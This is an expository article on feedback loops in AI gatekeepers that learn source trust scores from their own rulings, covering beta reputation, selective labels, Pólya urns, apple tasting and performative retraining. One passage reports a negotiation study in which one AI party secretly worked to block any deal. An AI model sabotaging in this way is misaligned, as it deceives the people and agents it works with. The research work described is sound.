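# Feedback loops in AI gatekeepers that learn which sources to trust from their own past rulings

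## How a gatekeeper scores its sources and what it never learns

An AI gatekeeper is a system, usually an AI model, that accepts or rejects submitted items such as bug reports, emails, forum posts or actions proposed by another AI agent. Many gatekeepers also keep a score for each sender, estimating how likely the sender's next item is to be good, and use it when judging that item. If only the gatekeeper's own decisions change the score, an early mistake can lead to later decisions that seem to confirm it.

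Suppose a software project uses an AI filter to screen its incoming security reports. A newcomer's first report describes a real flaw, but the write-up is terse and the filter rejects it. The filter then lowers the newcomer's score and takes that score into account when it judges the second report. This report also describes a real flaw, and although it is borderline, it would have passed if it had come from a sender with no history. Instead it fails, and the score drops again. No engineer has opened either report, so nobody on the project knows that the flaws exist, and the filter's records show two bad reports out of two. Bug bounty platforms, which pay outsiders for reports of software flaws, can come close to this.

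The newcomer in this case is a *source*: a person, account, domain or AI agent that submits items. A decision to accept or reject one item is a *ruling*, and the number attached to the source is its *trust score*, or reputation score. Rejecting a good item is a *false rejection*, and accepting a bad one is a *false acceptance*. The project will probably notice a false acceptance when an engineer loses an afternoon to a report that leads nowhere, but a false rejection produces no such event.

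### The beta reputation score

The standard formula for a trust score comes from electronic commerce. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, wanted a rating for traders on sites such as eBay, and they treated each trader as a process with some unknown probability of behaving well. If every probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start, then after some number of good and bad experiences the expected value of that probability is

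score = (1 + good) / (2 + good + bad).

A source with no history scores 1/2. Seven good experiences and one bad give 8/10, or 0.8. The score is named after the beta distribution, a curve that describes how belief is spread over the possible probabilities. The curve narrows as the counts grow, so although a source with fifty good items and fifty bad ones has the same score as a source with no history, its score rests on far firmer evidence.

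Traders change, so Jøsang and Ismail added a forgetting factor between 0 and 1, which multiplies both old counts before each new experience is added. A factor of 1 keeps all past experience at full weight, while 0 keeps only the latest. *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) gives the same system to language models that negotiate with one another and sets the factor at 0.9.

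With that value, and with each rejection counted as a bad experience, the first rejection makes the newcomer's counts 0 good and 1 bad, and the score falls from 0.5 to 1/3. At the second rejection, the old bad count shrinks to 0.9 and 1 is added, which makes 1.9, and the score falls to 1/3.9, or about 0.26. If the filter then accepts a third report, the bad count shrinks to 1.71, the good count becomes 1, and the score rises to 2/4.71, or about 0.42. That is still below the 0.5 given to a source that has sent no reports, even though all three of the newcomer's reports were good.

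Jøsang and Ismail intended the counts to come from ratings that the other trader supplied after each transaction, not from a filter. But the arithmetic works with counts from any source, so an operator who enters a filter's rulings gets a score that looks just like a track record.

### Ten rulings, three scores

*Verdict feedback* updates the trust score from the ruling, as if the ruling were the truth. *Outcome feedback* uses what happened after the gatekeeper accepted an item, so rejected items contribute nothing. *Audit feedback* uses an independent check of items picked either without regard to the ruling or at random at known rates.

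Take a source that submits ten reports, eight of them good. The gatekeeper accepts four (three good, one bad) and rejects six (five good, one bad). With no forgetting, the same ten rulings lead to these scores:

| Feedback | What enters the formula | Good | Bad | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict | All ten rulings | 4 | 6 | 5/12 = 0.42 |
| Outcome | Results of the four accepted reports | 3 | 1 | 4/6 = 0.67 |
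| Audit | A check of five reports drawn by lot | 4 | 1 | 5/7 = 0.71 |

The source's actual rate is 0.8. All three scores fall below it, partly because the formula starts at 1/2 and pulls scores based on short records toward that value. A small audit doesn't guarantee the most accurate score either. A sample of three good reports and two bad would have given 0.57, which is less accurate than the score from outcome feedback. The advantage of an audit is that such errors come from random sampling, so larger samples reduce them.

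The gap widens if the gatekeeper rejects ten more reports from this source, all of them good. Verdict feedback lowers the score to 5/22, or 0.23. Outcome feedback leaves it at 0.67, since the gatekeeper accepted none of them. If the auditor draws five of the new reports and finds them all good, the audited score rises to 10/12, or 0.83.

An auditor can check one accepted report in two and only one rejected report in ten, and still get a representative picture by counting each accepted report in the sample as two and each rejected report as ten. The probability that a report is checked is called its *propensity*, and the auditor must know it to make this correction. Auditing sources is older than AI gatekeepers. Jøsang and Ismail mention that Consumer Reports staff rated online merchants by making test purchases, which gave new merchants a way to establish themselves that most rating sites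 did not offer.

Real systems mix the three kinds of feedback, often without separating them in the score. *Deliberative Curation* (Johnson, 2026) proposes a protocol for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base. An agent's good count rises when the community accepts its contribution and its bad count rises when the community rejects it, which is verdict feedback. Reviewers also gain when their vote matches the final decision and lose when it does not, so the protocol counts agreement with the ruling as reliability. Scores can also change after a dispute, which a fresh panel hears without the original reviewers. This is more like an audit, but a challenger picks the item, and only items already in the knowledge base can be challenged. An agent whose contribution was wrongly rejected may instead resubmit it after a waiting period, with new evidence or a real revision, if its reputation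 score is high enough.

*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes a stricter design for software that settles contradictions between agents writing to a common memory. The software changes its trust in an agent only on the basis of outcomes that someone outside it has adjudicated. In principle, this prevents its own rulings from influencing its later trust in the agents. The design leaves open who would adjudicate in daily use, and the experiments don't answer that question because their trust values either came from labelled training data or stayed fixed at 0.5.

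### Selective labels

Outcome feedback seems the natural compromise, since it is easy to collect and reflects what actually happened, but it covers only the cases that an earlier decision let through. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with bail. A court learns whether a defendant will fail to return only if the judge releases that defendant. Because the judge did not choose whom to release at random, the released defendants are a poor guide to those detained.

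Learning theorists call this structure "apple tasting", after a toy problem in which a learner at a packing plant can find out whether an apple is rotten only by tasting it. *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021) lists spam filtering among the applications. In the notation of *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), a learner that predicts 0 receives no label and records a star in its history instead. In that notation, every item a gatekeeper rejects is logged as a star, and verdict feedback in effect replaces each star with "bad".

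Because labels are missing for whatever a filter rejects, past data can show that the filter should be stricter but can't directly show that it should be looser. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) recalls consulting for a microlending company that wanted to know whether a model could improve on its loan officers. When the model would have refused a loan that the officers had made, the company could check whether the borrower had repaid. When the model would have made a loan that the officers had refused, there was no outcome to check. D'Amour notes that the harm from visible errors, loans that default, falls mostly on the lender, while the harm from invisible errors, loans wrongly refused, falls mostly on the applicant.

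More data of the same kind reduces the random error in the gatekeeper's estimate but not the bias. Suppose half of a source's reports are short and half are long, 90 percent of the short ones and 60 percent of the long ones are good, and the gatekeeper accepts only long ones. Its estimate will be somewhere around 60 percent after ten accepted reports and very close to 60 percent after ten thousand, although the source's true rate is 75 percent.

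Retraining can make a model's errors worse. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves this with a deliberately simple example. The population has two groups of cases, one with 90 percent of the cases and the other with 10 percent, and every case in both is good. The model has a single adjustable number, which sets how strongly it prefers the small group. The best value for the whole population is zero, meaning no preference. But if the model starts with even a slight preference, it accepts only the small group. Its new training data then contains only good outcomes from that group, and the best fit to that data is the strongest preference the model allows. Further rounds add only more cases from the same group. The example is contrived in one respect, since a model with one more adjustable number could have represented "both groups are good".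 It proves that the error can be as large as the model permits, even in a population that never changes, but it doesn't show how often such extreme errors happen.

Statisticians have corrections for unrepresentative samples, but De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that these often fail here, even when the data contain everything the decision-maker saw. The problem is worse if the decision-maker also saw something that nobody recorded, as a judge in a courtroom does. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact estimates only if the recorded facts account for which labels are missing and there is strict overlap, meaning roughly that every kind of case has a real chance of acceptance. An AI gatekeeper is more likely than a judge to meet the first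 condition, because an operator can log every input to the model, but it is often less likely to meet the second. Judges disagree about the same defendant, so some defendants of nearly every kind go free, whereas a model with a fixed cut-off rejects the same kind of item every time unless the operator releases or audits some rejected items at random.

### Two ways the loop closes

A trust score can affect the evidence about its own accuracy by two routes, and they call for different remedies.

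One route is admission, where the score decides whether anyone looks at the item. Johnson's protocol sets a minimum score below which an agent may not contribute. Johnson doesn't specify the value, but if it were 0.3, two straight rejections would shut out a newcomer by lowering its score to 0.25. The newcomer could not earn the score back, because newcomers may not review or file disputes either. A source is in *lock-out* when its score is so low that none of its items gets in and the score can no longer recover.

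Whether a low score recovers with time depends on the formula. Jøsang and Ismail's forgetting factor acts only when new feedback arrives, so a source that receives none keeps its score indefinitely. Johnson's version does decay with time, but it shrinks the good and bad counts in equal proportion, so their ratio and the score stay the same. Jlassi and colleagues instead let trust drift back toward 0.5 with a half-life of 30 days, so a score of 0.25 would climb past 0.3 in about ten days. However, a source that deserves its low score recovers in the same way.

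A gatekeeper can admit sources under different levels of oversight. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes mandatory oversight for AI agents with low trust and minimal intervention for those with high reputations. This saves effort where checking seems least needed. But because the agents with the best scores are checked least often, an undeserved high score may take the longest to correct.

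The other route is through judgment, where the gatekeeper reads every item but the score affects how it evaluates each one. In the negotiation games of Sarker and colleagues, one party secretly worked to prevent any deal, and the others carried trust scores from game to game. Among offers that met the voter's own minimum, agents accepted proposals from low-trust parties 9.0 to 39.9 percentage points less often than proposals from high-trust ones. Much of this suspicion was justified, since in most conditions the low-trust proposer was usually the saboteur. With one scoring method, though, most of the low-trust proposals that Gemini-2.5-Flash voted on came from honest parties who merely bargained hard, and it was still more reluctant to accept low-trust proposals. The scores also made the models discuss the proposer's credibility more often, from about 2 percent of votes without scores to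 91 to 99 percent for Grok-4.1-Fast and 20 to 63 percent for Gemini.

Those offers differed in content as well as in who made them. Experiments that hold the text fixed and change only a label isolate the effect of the source, and they find smaller and less regular shifts. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) had six language models, all now old, choose between pairs of answers, then swapped the author labels. The judges favoured experts over other humans, humans over AI models, and AI models over unknown authors. For GPT-4o, the swap shifted about 6 percent of verdicts on factual questions. The judges' written reasons almost never mentioned the label, so an operator reading them would miss the effect. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), the stated author changed the scores of identical research proposals, in a direction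 that depended on which quality was being assessed. The actual author made no significant difference. *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) found a gap of only about 0.1 on a seven-point scale between answers labelled as the model's own and answers labelled as another assistant's. The models corrected every wrong answer in the matched comparison under both labels. None of these labels was a trust score built from past rulings, so the studies show that a judge can respond to the source but give little indication of how strongly a gatekeeper would respond to a score of 0.26.

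If a source has a poor record based on outcomes or audits, a careful judge should demand more from its next item. The mistake is to count the resulting rejection as new evidence about the source. Suppose a gatekeeper uses the trust score as its starting probability that an item is good, and accepts the item if the final probability is at least one half. It accepts an item from a source with no record even when the content is evenly balanced between good and bad. After one rejection, the source's score is 1/3, and the content must favour "good" by two to one. After two rejections the content must favour it by three to one, and after nine by ten to one. Under verdict feedback, the bar can rise this far without any information about the source from outside the gatekeeper.

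## Mathematical results on when an early error becomes permanent

A newcomer whose first reports turn out badly can end up locked out even if most of its later reports would have been good. Two illustrative models, simple enough to solve by hand, give the exact odds of this, though no deployed gatekeeper works exactly like either. Both use the beta reputation score without forgetting. In the first, each item from the source is good with a fixed probability, regardless of earlier items.

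### Outcome feedback: one good source in four shut out

The score formula starts every source with one good and one bad pseudo-count, imaginary items that stand in for a record. Suppose the gatekeeper accepts everything from a source while its score is at least 0.5, and learns the truth about each item it accepts. The score is at least 0.5 exactly when the source has sent at least as many good items as bad ones, so the source is locked out as soon as its bad items outnumber its good ones by one.

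Call the number of good items minus the number of bad ones the source's lead. It rises by one with probability p, the source's true quality, and falls by one with probability q = 1 − p. Let r be the probability that the lead ever drops one below its present level. Either the next item is bad, and the drop has happened, or the next item is good, and the lead must then drop by one twice over. This gives

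r = q + p·r²,

which has two solutions, r = 1 and r = q/p. If p is above one half, the lead grows on average and has a real chance of never falling back, so r must be the smaller solution, q/p. If p is one half or less, r is 1.

For a source that is good 80 percent of the time, r is 0.2/0.8, or 25 percent. Nearly all of this risk comes from the first three items. A bad first item accounts for 20 of the 25 percentage points, and the sequence good, bad, bad accounts for another 3.2.

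A more generous starting point makes lock-out much less likely. With three good pseudo-counts and one bad, a new source scores 0.75, and its lead has to drop by three before it is locked out. The probability of that is (1/4)³, or 1/64.

| Share of the source's items that are good | Lock-out from a 1–1 start | Lock-out from a 3–1 start |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 25% | 1.6% |
| 60% | 67% | 30% |
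| 40% | 100%, after 5 accepted items on average | 100%, after 15 accepted items on average |

The gatekeeper always catches the source that is good only 40 percent of the time. The generous start delays this, so the gatekeeper lets through an average of nine bad items instead of three. Whether sparing most of the sources that are good 80 percent of the time justifies the extra bad items depends on how many sources of each kind there are and how much harm a bad item does.

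A gatekeeper that trusts a bad source too much keeps accepting its items, and the bad ones lower the source's score. If it trusts a good source too little, it stops accepting items and so gets no new evidence that could raise the score. An operator can't find these mistakes by looking through the files of locked-out sources, because each file from a 1–1 start contains exactly one more bad item than good, whether the source's true quality is 40 percent or 90.

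### Verdict feedback: a score that measures luck

In the second model, the gatekeeper accepts each item with probability equal to the source's score, then adds its own ruling to the counts.

Mathematicians know this process as Pólya's urn. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. At each step someone draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. According to *A survey of random processes with reinforcement*, Pólya introduced the model to describe the spread of infectious disease, among other things. For a gatekeeper, red balls are acceptances, black balls are rejections, and the share of red balls is the trust score.

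The gatekeeper accepts both of the first two items with probability 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 and rejects both with the same probability. That leaves 1/3 for one of each, so 0, 1 and 2 acceptances are equally likely. After n items, any particular order of k acceptances and n − k rejections has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such orders, so the probability of k acceptances is 1/(n + 1) for every k from 0 to n. As the record grows, the score settles at a value that is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

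This calculation does not depend on the quality of the items, so a source has a 10 percent chance of settling below 0.1 whether its items are all good or all bad.

The first few rulings affect where the score settles. After one rejection, the chance that the score will settle above one half is 1/4, and after two it is 1/8. Later rulings don't tend to undo this effect. At a score of 1/3, the next ruling raises the score to 1/2 with probability 1/3 and lowers it to 1/4 with probability 2/3, so the expected score is still 1/3. The acceptance probability never reaches zero, so the source is never completely locked out, but the score moves less as the record gets longer.

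A score that has stopped moving looks exactly like a measurement of the source's quality. *Vertex-reinforced random walk on Z visits finitely many states* points out that the shares in a Pólya urn can be read as the running estimates of a statistician who observes a process of unknown quality and starts out considering every quality equally likely. The files produced by verdict feedback therefore have the same statistical pattern as files that reflect real differences among sources whose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 1, and no test that uses only the rulings could tell the two apart.

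### Gatekeepers that also read the item

Few gatekeepers would rule on a source's score alone. The others can be modelled with a generalised urn, in which G(x) is the probability that the gatekeeper accepts an item when the source's score is x. *The trace-reinforced ants process does not find shortest paths* (2021) sets out that, if G is smooth, the score converges to a value where G(x) = x and the slope of G is at most 1. *The two-nest ants process on triangle-series-parallel graphs* (2026) notes that the result still holds when a fixed amount is added to the denominator, as pseudo-counts do. The score therefore has a short list of possible end points, instead of the uniform spread of the original urn.

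Suppose the gatekeeper gives the score a weight w and the item's content the remaining weight, so that

G(x) = w·x + (1 − w)·a,

where a is the share of the source's items that the gatekeeper would accept if it did not know the sender. For any w below 1, the only end point is a. Early luck washes out, but systematic misjudgment stays. If the source is good 80 percent of the time and the gatekeeper, put off by terse writing, would accept only half of its good items and none of its bad ones, the score converges to 0.4.

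An early error can also wash out extremely slowly. The expected gap between a and the score shrinks roughly in proportion to the record's length raised to the power −(1 − w). With w at 0.5, the record must grow fourfold to halve the gap. With w at 0.9, it must grow about a thousandfold, and few sources will last long enough for that.

With other shapes of G, the outcome depends on luck again. Suppose the gatekeeper always accepts one item in ten because it is plainly good and always rejects another one in ten because it is plainly bad. For the other eight, the chance of acceptance follows the S-shaped curve 3x² − 2x³, which is about 16 percent at a score of 0.25 and 84 percent at 0.75. The equation G(x) = x now has three solutions: 0.15, 0.5 and 0.85. At 0.5 the slope is 1.2, so the score cannot settle there. A source that starts at 1–1 is equally likely to end near 0.15 or near 0.85, even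 if it sends the same mix of items in both cases. A gatekeeper can behave this way if it uses reputation mainly to decide borderline cases, which sounds like a reasonable policy.

### Apple tasting: accepting some doubtful items in order to learn

In both models, the gatekeeper makes no effort to find out what it is missing. Helmbold, Littlestone and Long studied how well a learner can do if it tries, first in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning* (1992) and then further in *Apple tasting* (2000). The learner receives items one at a time, possibly chosen by an opponent. In the basic version, some rule available to the learner labels every item correctly, and the learner has to find it.

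Their method starts from an ordinary learning algorithm designed for a setting where every ruling gets checked. Suppose the algorithm would make at most M₊ false acceptances and M₋ false rejections in that setting. The converted learner follows the algorithm's rulings, except that when the algorithm would reject an item, the learner accepts it anyway with probability √(M₋/T), where T is the total number of items. The algorithm updates only on items that the learner accepted.

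Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate the guarantee and its proof. The expected number of mistakes is at most

M₊ + 2√(T·M₋).

One of the two square-root terms comes from exploration, because the learner overrides at most T × √(M₋/T) = √(T·M₋) rejections on average, and at worst all of those items are bad. The other comes from good items that are still wrongly rejected. Each time the algorithm is wrong to reject, it repeats the error until a random acceptance exposes it, which takes about √(T/M₋) good items. This can happen M₋ times, for a total of about √(T·M₋).

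With 10,000 items, M₊ = 10 and M₋ = 4, the learner overrides 2 percent of rejections and makes at most 410 mistakes on average. With a million items, it overrides 0.2 percent and makes at most 4,010, so the bound on its average error rate falls from about 4 percent to 0.4 percent. Without any overrides, a single wrong belief could lead the learner to reject every good item in the stream.

A cleverer method can sometimes avoid the square root, depending on whether good or bad sources are the exception. In one example, 100 newcomers each send 100 items, and at most one newcomer is good and sends only good items. Trying one item from everybody can cause about 100 false acceptances, while leaving newcomers untried risks 100 false rejections. Either approach can lead to on the order of 100 mistakes, the square root of the 10,000 items sent. If instead exactly one newcomer is bad, the gatekeeper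 can accept everyone until it receives a bad item, then block the sender and make no further mistakes. If every ruling were checked, the gatekeeper would need to make no more than one mistake in either case.

Raman and colleagues prove that when some rule in the repertoire is perfect, the unavoidable number of mistakes over T rulings must either stay constant, grow like √T or grow like T. A new measure of the repertoire, the effective width, determines which one applies. If the width is 1, the learner can keep mistakes constant by accepting whenever any rule still in contention favours acceptance. If it is finite but larger than 1, mistakes grow like √T. If it is infinite, they grow like T, which means the learner cannot learn at all.

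In practice, labels are noisy and no rule is perfect. For this case, Raman and colleagues measure regret, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best single rule. They adapt an algorithm that weighs the advice of N experts and accepts each item with a probability that never falls below a small floor. After accepting an item and observing its label, the algorithm divides the resulting loss by the probability of acceptance, the propensity correction used in audits. The expected regret is at most 3√(T ln N). With ten experts and 10,000 items, the floor is about 1 percent and the expected regret is at most about 455.

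A learner can also explore without randomising. In *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024), the learner counts, for each expert, how often it rejected an item that the expert recommended accepting. An expert's weight grows exponentially with this count, and once the experts in favour of an item have enough combined weight, the learner accepts it and finds out whether that was right. If one expert is perfect, this leads to only slightly more mistakes than randomising. But if even the best expert makes about √T mistakes over T items, the bound on the learner's mistakes grows roughly like √T with randomisation and like T to the power 3/4 without it. For 10,000 items, that is 100 against 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

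Another possible remedy is to let the gatekeeper choose the order in which it works through its queue. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (November 2026) analyses this version and finds four possible growth rates for mistakes: constant, at most logarithmic, about √n and proportional to n, where n is the number of items. Raman and colleagues had found three. Some problems become easier, including some that were unlearnable in the fixed order, but the case of the one good newcomer does not. The rate stays near √n whenever there are arbitrarily large sets of cases in which either none or any single one might be good. With noisy labels, it never drops below about √n for any repertoire that includes a real choice. A gatekeeper that controls its queue therefore still has to accept some items that will probably turn out bad.

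These are worst-case guarantees, and achieving them may require too many labels for a practical filter. *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (2007) reports that one-sided feedback can severely impair classical learners that update only on their mistakes. According to *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback* (Bechavod and Roth, 2022), the 2007 paper uses active learning, in which the learner picks the most informative items to check, to reduce the number of labels that apple tasting requires in practice.

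### Why a fixed cut-off can stay wrong

In industry, an operator usually trains a model on the outcomes of accepted items, accepts whatever the model rates above a cut-off, and retrains from time to time. *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) examines when this process fails to correct an early error. If the initial policy rejects some group of cases that deserves acceptance, the observed data include no outcomes for that group, so at least one of the models that perform best on those data will keep rejecting it.

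They illustrate this with simulated lending based on FICO credit scores, which run from 300 to 820 in their data. A new bank breaks even if borrowers repay 70 percent of its loans. It first lends only to applicants who score above some cut-off, collects repayment data from a sample of 10,000 applicants, fits a model and adopts the model's rule. Initial cut-offs of 650 or higher led to practically useless rules, however much data the bank collected. Lower cut-offs led to rules close to the best possible one, because the model extrapolated reasonably well from applicants above the cut-off to those below it. A bank that starts with a fixed cut-off can therefore succeed, but its success depends on how well its model extrapolates, which the bank can't check.

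Retraining may not correct an early error. Many learning algorithms change their decision rule only when it makes errors on the training data. A bank that lends only to its safest applicants may see every loan repaid, so the data contain no errors and the rule doesn't change. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that, under an algorithm of this type, an overly strict policy with no errors in its data never reaches the best policy. A gatekeeper whose accepted items are all good is in the same position, and its operator is likely to take the record as proof that the filter works.

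An operator can avoid making an early error permanent by using what Kilbertus and colleagues call an exploring policy, which gives every kind of case some chance of acceptance, however small. The operator can then correct for the differing chances of acceptance, as in an audit. The best policy may be a fixed cut-off, but a learner may have to use randomised policies to find it. Kilbertus and colleagues add that a predetermined schedule, such as accepting every tenth case, could work as well as random selection. They also propose a policy that always accepts the cases its model rates highly and randomises only among the rest, so that no highly rated case is rejected by chance.

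Small acceptance probabilities make estimates noisier. If the gatekeeper accepts one kind of item 1 percent of the time, each accepted item counts as a hundred, so a few unlucky draws can change the estimate a lot.

### How lenient to be with a newcomer

Exploration costs something while it lasts, and the result for exploring policies leaves that cost out. Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, puts it in. The model fits a single source well, since it treats all cases as interchangeable draws with one unknown success rate and tracks that rate with a beta distribution. An accepted good item earns 1 − c, an accepted bad item loses c, and a rejected item earns nothing, so c is the success rate at which acceptance breaks even. Each later item counts for a factor γ less than the one before. If s is the current score, the value V of dealing with the source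 is

V = max{ s − c + γ·[ s·V(after a good item) + (1 − s)·V(after a bad item) ], 0 }.

The zero stands for rejecting the source from now on. Wei proves that the best policy is a cut-off on the score that starts below c and rises toward c as outcomes accumulate. The cut-off starts lower because, when the gatekeeper has seen few outcomes, it has more to learn and can use what it learns for longer.

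The first model above had no such leniency. Suppose c = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, and the newcomer's first item is bad, so its score is 1/3. Accepting the next item loses 1/6 of a unit on average. But with probability 1/6 the next two items are both good, which raises the score to 0.6, and accepting everything from that source afterwards is then worth about 10 units. Weighted by its probability and discounted to today, that gain is worth roughly 1.6 units, about ten times the expected loss. A patient gatekeeper should therefore keep accepting items after a bad first one, the event responsible for most of the lock-outs in the first model.

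Even so, the optimal policy permanently locks out some good sources once their scores fall below the cut-off. Wei's model allows this because it discounts future gains, which limits how much loss is worth accepting now to learn more about a source. When Wei removes the discount and maximises the long-run average instead, the gatekeeper should accept with some positive probability at every score, however low, because any finite loss from learning becomes negligible over an infinite future. Permanent lock-out is therefore sensible only for an operator who values the near future more than the distant one. The calculation leaves out the source's own losses from a wrongful rejection.

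Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, extends the policy to cases that differ in visible ways. With a limited number of types, the gatekeeper runs a separate policy for each. With unlimited variety, a model estimates the success rate, and a measure of the model's confidence replaces the number of past outcomes. For trust scores, this means a score of 0.4 based on two items should lead to a different ruling than the same score based on two hundred.

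Thompson sampling, the method studied in *Apple Tasting Revisited*, achieves something similar through randomness. The learner draws one plausible value at random from its current beliefs and acts as if it were true. In the first model, it would accept the newcomer with probability 1/4 after one bad item, 1/8 after two and about 1/1,000 after nine, so the probability falls with each bad item but never reaches zero.

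### Changing quality and strategic sources

Most of these results assume that quality is stable. The lock-out calculation and Wei's policies assume a fixed success rate, Kilbertus and colleagues assume a fixed population, and *Apple Tasting Revisited* assumes a fixed relation between an item's features and its quality. The worst-case bounds allow items to arrive in any order, even one chosen by an adversary, but they compare the learner with a single unchanging rule. The urn is the exception because it does not include quality. All the models with outcome feedback also assume that observed outcomes are correct.

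Sources that adapt to the gatekeeper's rule need a separate analysis. Harris (2023) begins one in *Strategic Apple Tasting* for applicants who alter what the decision-maker sees.

If quality can change, even a correct lock-out can become a mistake later. A newcomer whose items are good 40 percent of the time at first, and 80 percent after a month of practice, will probably be locked out before the improvement shows. The gatekeeper also takes longer to lock out a source that turns bad after building a good record. In the first model, a source that sends 100 good items and then only bad ones gets 101 bad items accepted before lock-out.

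The natural fix is Jøsang and Ismail's forgetting factor, which at 0.9 reduces those 101 bad items to seven. But it also limits a source's good count to 10, so seven bad items in a row are enough to lock out any source, however long and clean its earlier record. With a hard cut-off, a source that is good 80 percent of the time will therefore eventually be locked out. A run of seven bad items takes about 98,000 items to appear on average, and other mixtures of good and bad items can lock the source out sooner. Without forgetting, the same source has a 75 percent chance of never being locked out.

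## Mathematical results on retraining with data the filter has shaped

A filter changes the traffic it receives, but most of the models so far treat that traffic as fixed while the filter learns about it. Sources may give up after a few rejections, send more once the filter trusts them, or rewrite their submissions to suit it. An operator who retrains the filter on this month's traffic is therefore using data that last month's filter helped to produce.

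In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues set out the standard framework for this problem. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. In their opening example, a bank expects an applicant to default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

### Stable models and optimal models

Let θ stand for a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Ordinary machine learning assumes one fixed distribution of data. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the mix of items and outcomes that arises once model θ is in use. Retraining then follows a simple rule, which they call repeated risk minimisation:

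next θ = the model with the lowest average loss on D(current θ),

where the loss is a penalty for wrong predictions. A model is *performatively stable* if this rule returns it unchanged, so that it is the best fit to the data its own deployment produces. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model would have a lower loss after deployment, with each model judged on the data that it would itself produce.

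The two can differ even in a very simple case, adapted here from an example by Perdomo and colleagues. A filter receives items from two kinds of source. Without the filter's influence, 70 percent of the first kind's items and 30 percent of the second kind's are good. The filter predicts 50 + s percent for the first kind and 50 − s percent for the second, and s is the only number it learns. The predictions push the sources' true rates in the same direction, to 70 + s/4 percent for the first kind and 30 − s/4 percent for the second.

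Retraining from s = 0 gives 20, then 25, then 26.25, and converges to about 26.7, where the filter predicts 76.7 and 23.3 percent and both predictions match the true rates. The model with the lowest squared error after deployment has s = 40. It predicts 90 and 10 percent when the true rates are 80 and 20, yet its average squared error is 0.170, against 0.179 for the stable model. Its exaggerated predictions widen the gap between the two kinds of source, which makes their items easier to predict. In their survey *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call this steering, as distinct from learning. An operator may well not want it, since part of the gain comes from making weak sources weaker.

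### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ρ = ε·β/γ < 1.

The sensitivity ε measures how far the traffic shifts when the model's parameters change by one unit. It is high if sources watch the filter's rulings and adapt, and zero if they ignore the filter. The smoothness constant β measures how much a shift in the data can change the direction training pushes the parameters. The strong convexity γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its minimum. If γ is small, many different filters fit the data almost equally well, and a slight change in traffic can move the best fit a long way.

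Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most ρ. At ρ = 0.5, ten rounds cut the distance to about a thousandth of its original size or less, while at ρ = 0.9 the same reduction can take 66 rounds. In the example with two kinds of source, ρ is 1/4.

Retraining can fail to converge if any of the conditions is missing, and a filter with a hard cut-off can easily violate the sensitivity condition. Suppose a source works carefully while its trust score is below 0.5, producing only good items, and carelessly once the score reaches 0.5, producing only bad ones. No score is stable in this case, and if the operator always resets the score to match the latest data, it alternates between 0 and 1 forever. Such jumps also occur in practice. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, point to public schools in Wisconsin,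 where students' chances of graduating jump at the predicted probability below which schools assign extra help.

When the traffic responds smoothly but strongly, stable models exist but may be infeasible to compute. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, prove that once ρ is even slightly above 1, finding a stable model is as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game, a problem with no known efficient algorithm.

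### Why a stable filter can still be wrong

An operator can test for stability by fitting a new model to current traffic and checking whether the old model performs equally well on it. Passing this test is weak evidence that the old model is good. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, who compare a stable model to an echo chamber, note that current data generally provide no information about how a different model would perform once deployed.

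*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) proves that the only stable model can also be the worst one available. The paper's example is abstract, but it can be applied to a filter. Let θ, between 0 and 1, be the weight that a filter gives to test cases in bug reports. Sources take more care over test cases when the filter gives them more weight, so the test cases' value as a signal is z = 0.75θ. The loss to minimize is θ²/2 − θz. Retraining treats z as fixed, so it sets θ = z.

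Starting from θ = 1, the operator sees z = 0.75 and lowers the weight to 0.75. On the current data this improves the loss from −0.25 to −0.28, but sources then take less care, and the loss after deployment is −0.14. The weight continues to fall, to 0.56, 0.42 and eventually 0, where the loss is 0, the highest in the range. Because ρ is 0.75 here, the convergence theorem applies and guarantees that retraining will reach this worst model. Perdomo and colleagues had shown that stable and optimal models lie close together when the traffic reacts weakly enough, but Miller and colleagues point out that the earlier bound is too loose to rule anything out in cases like this one.

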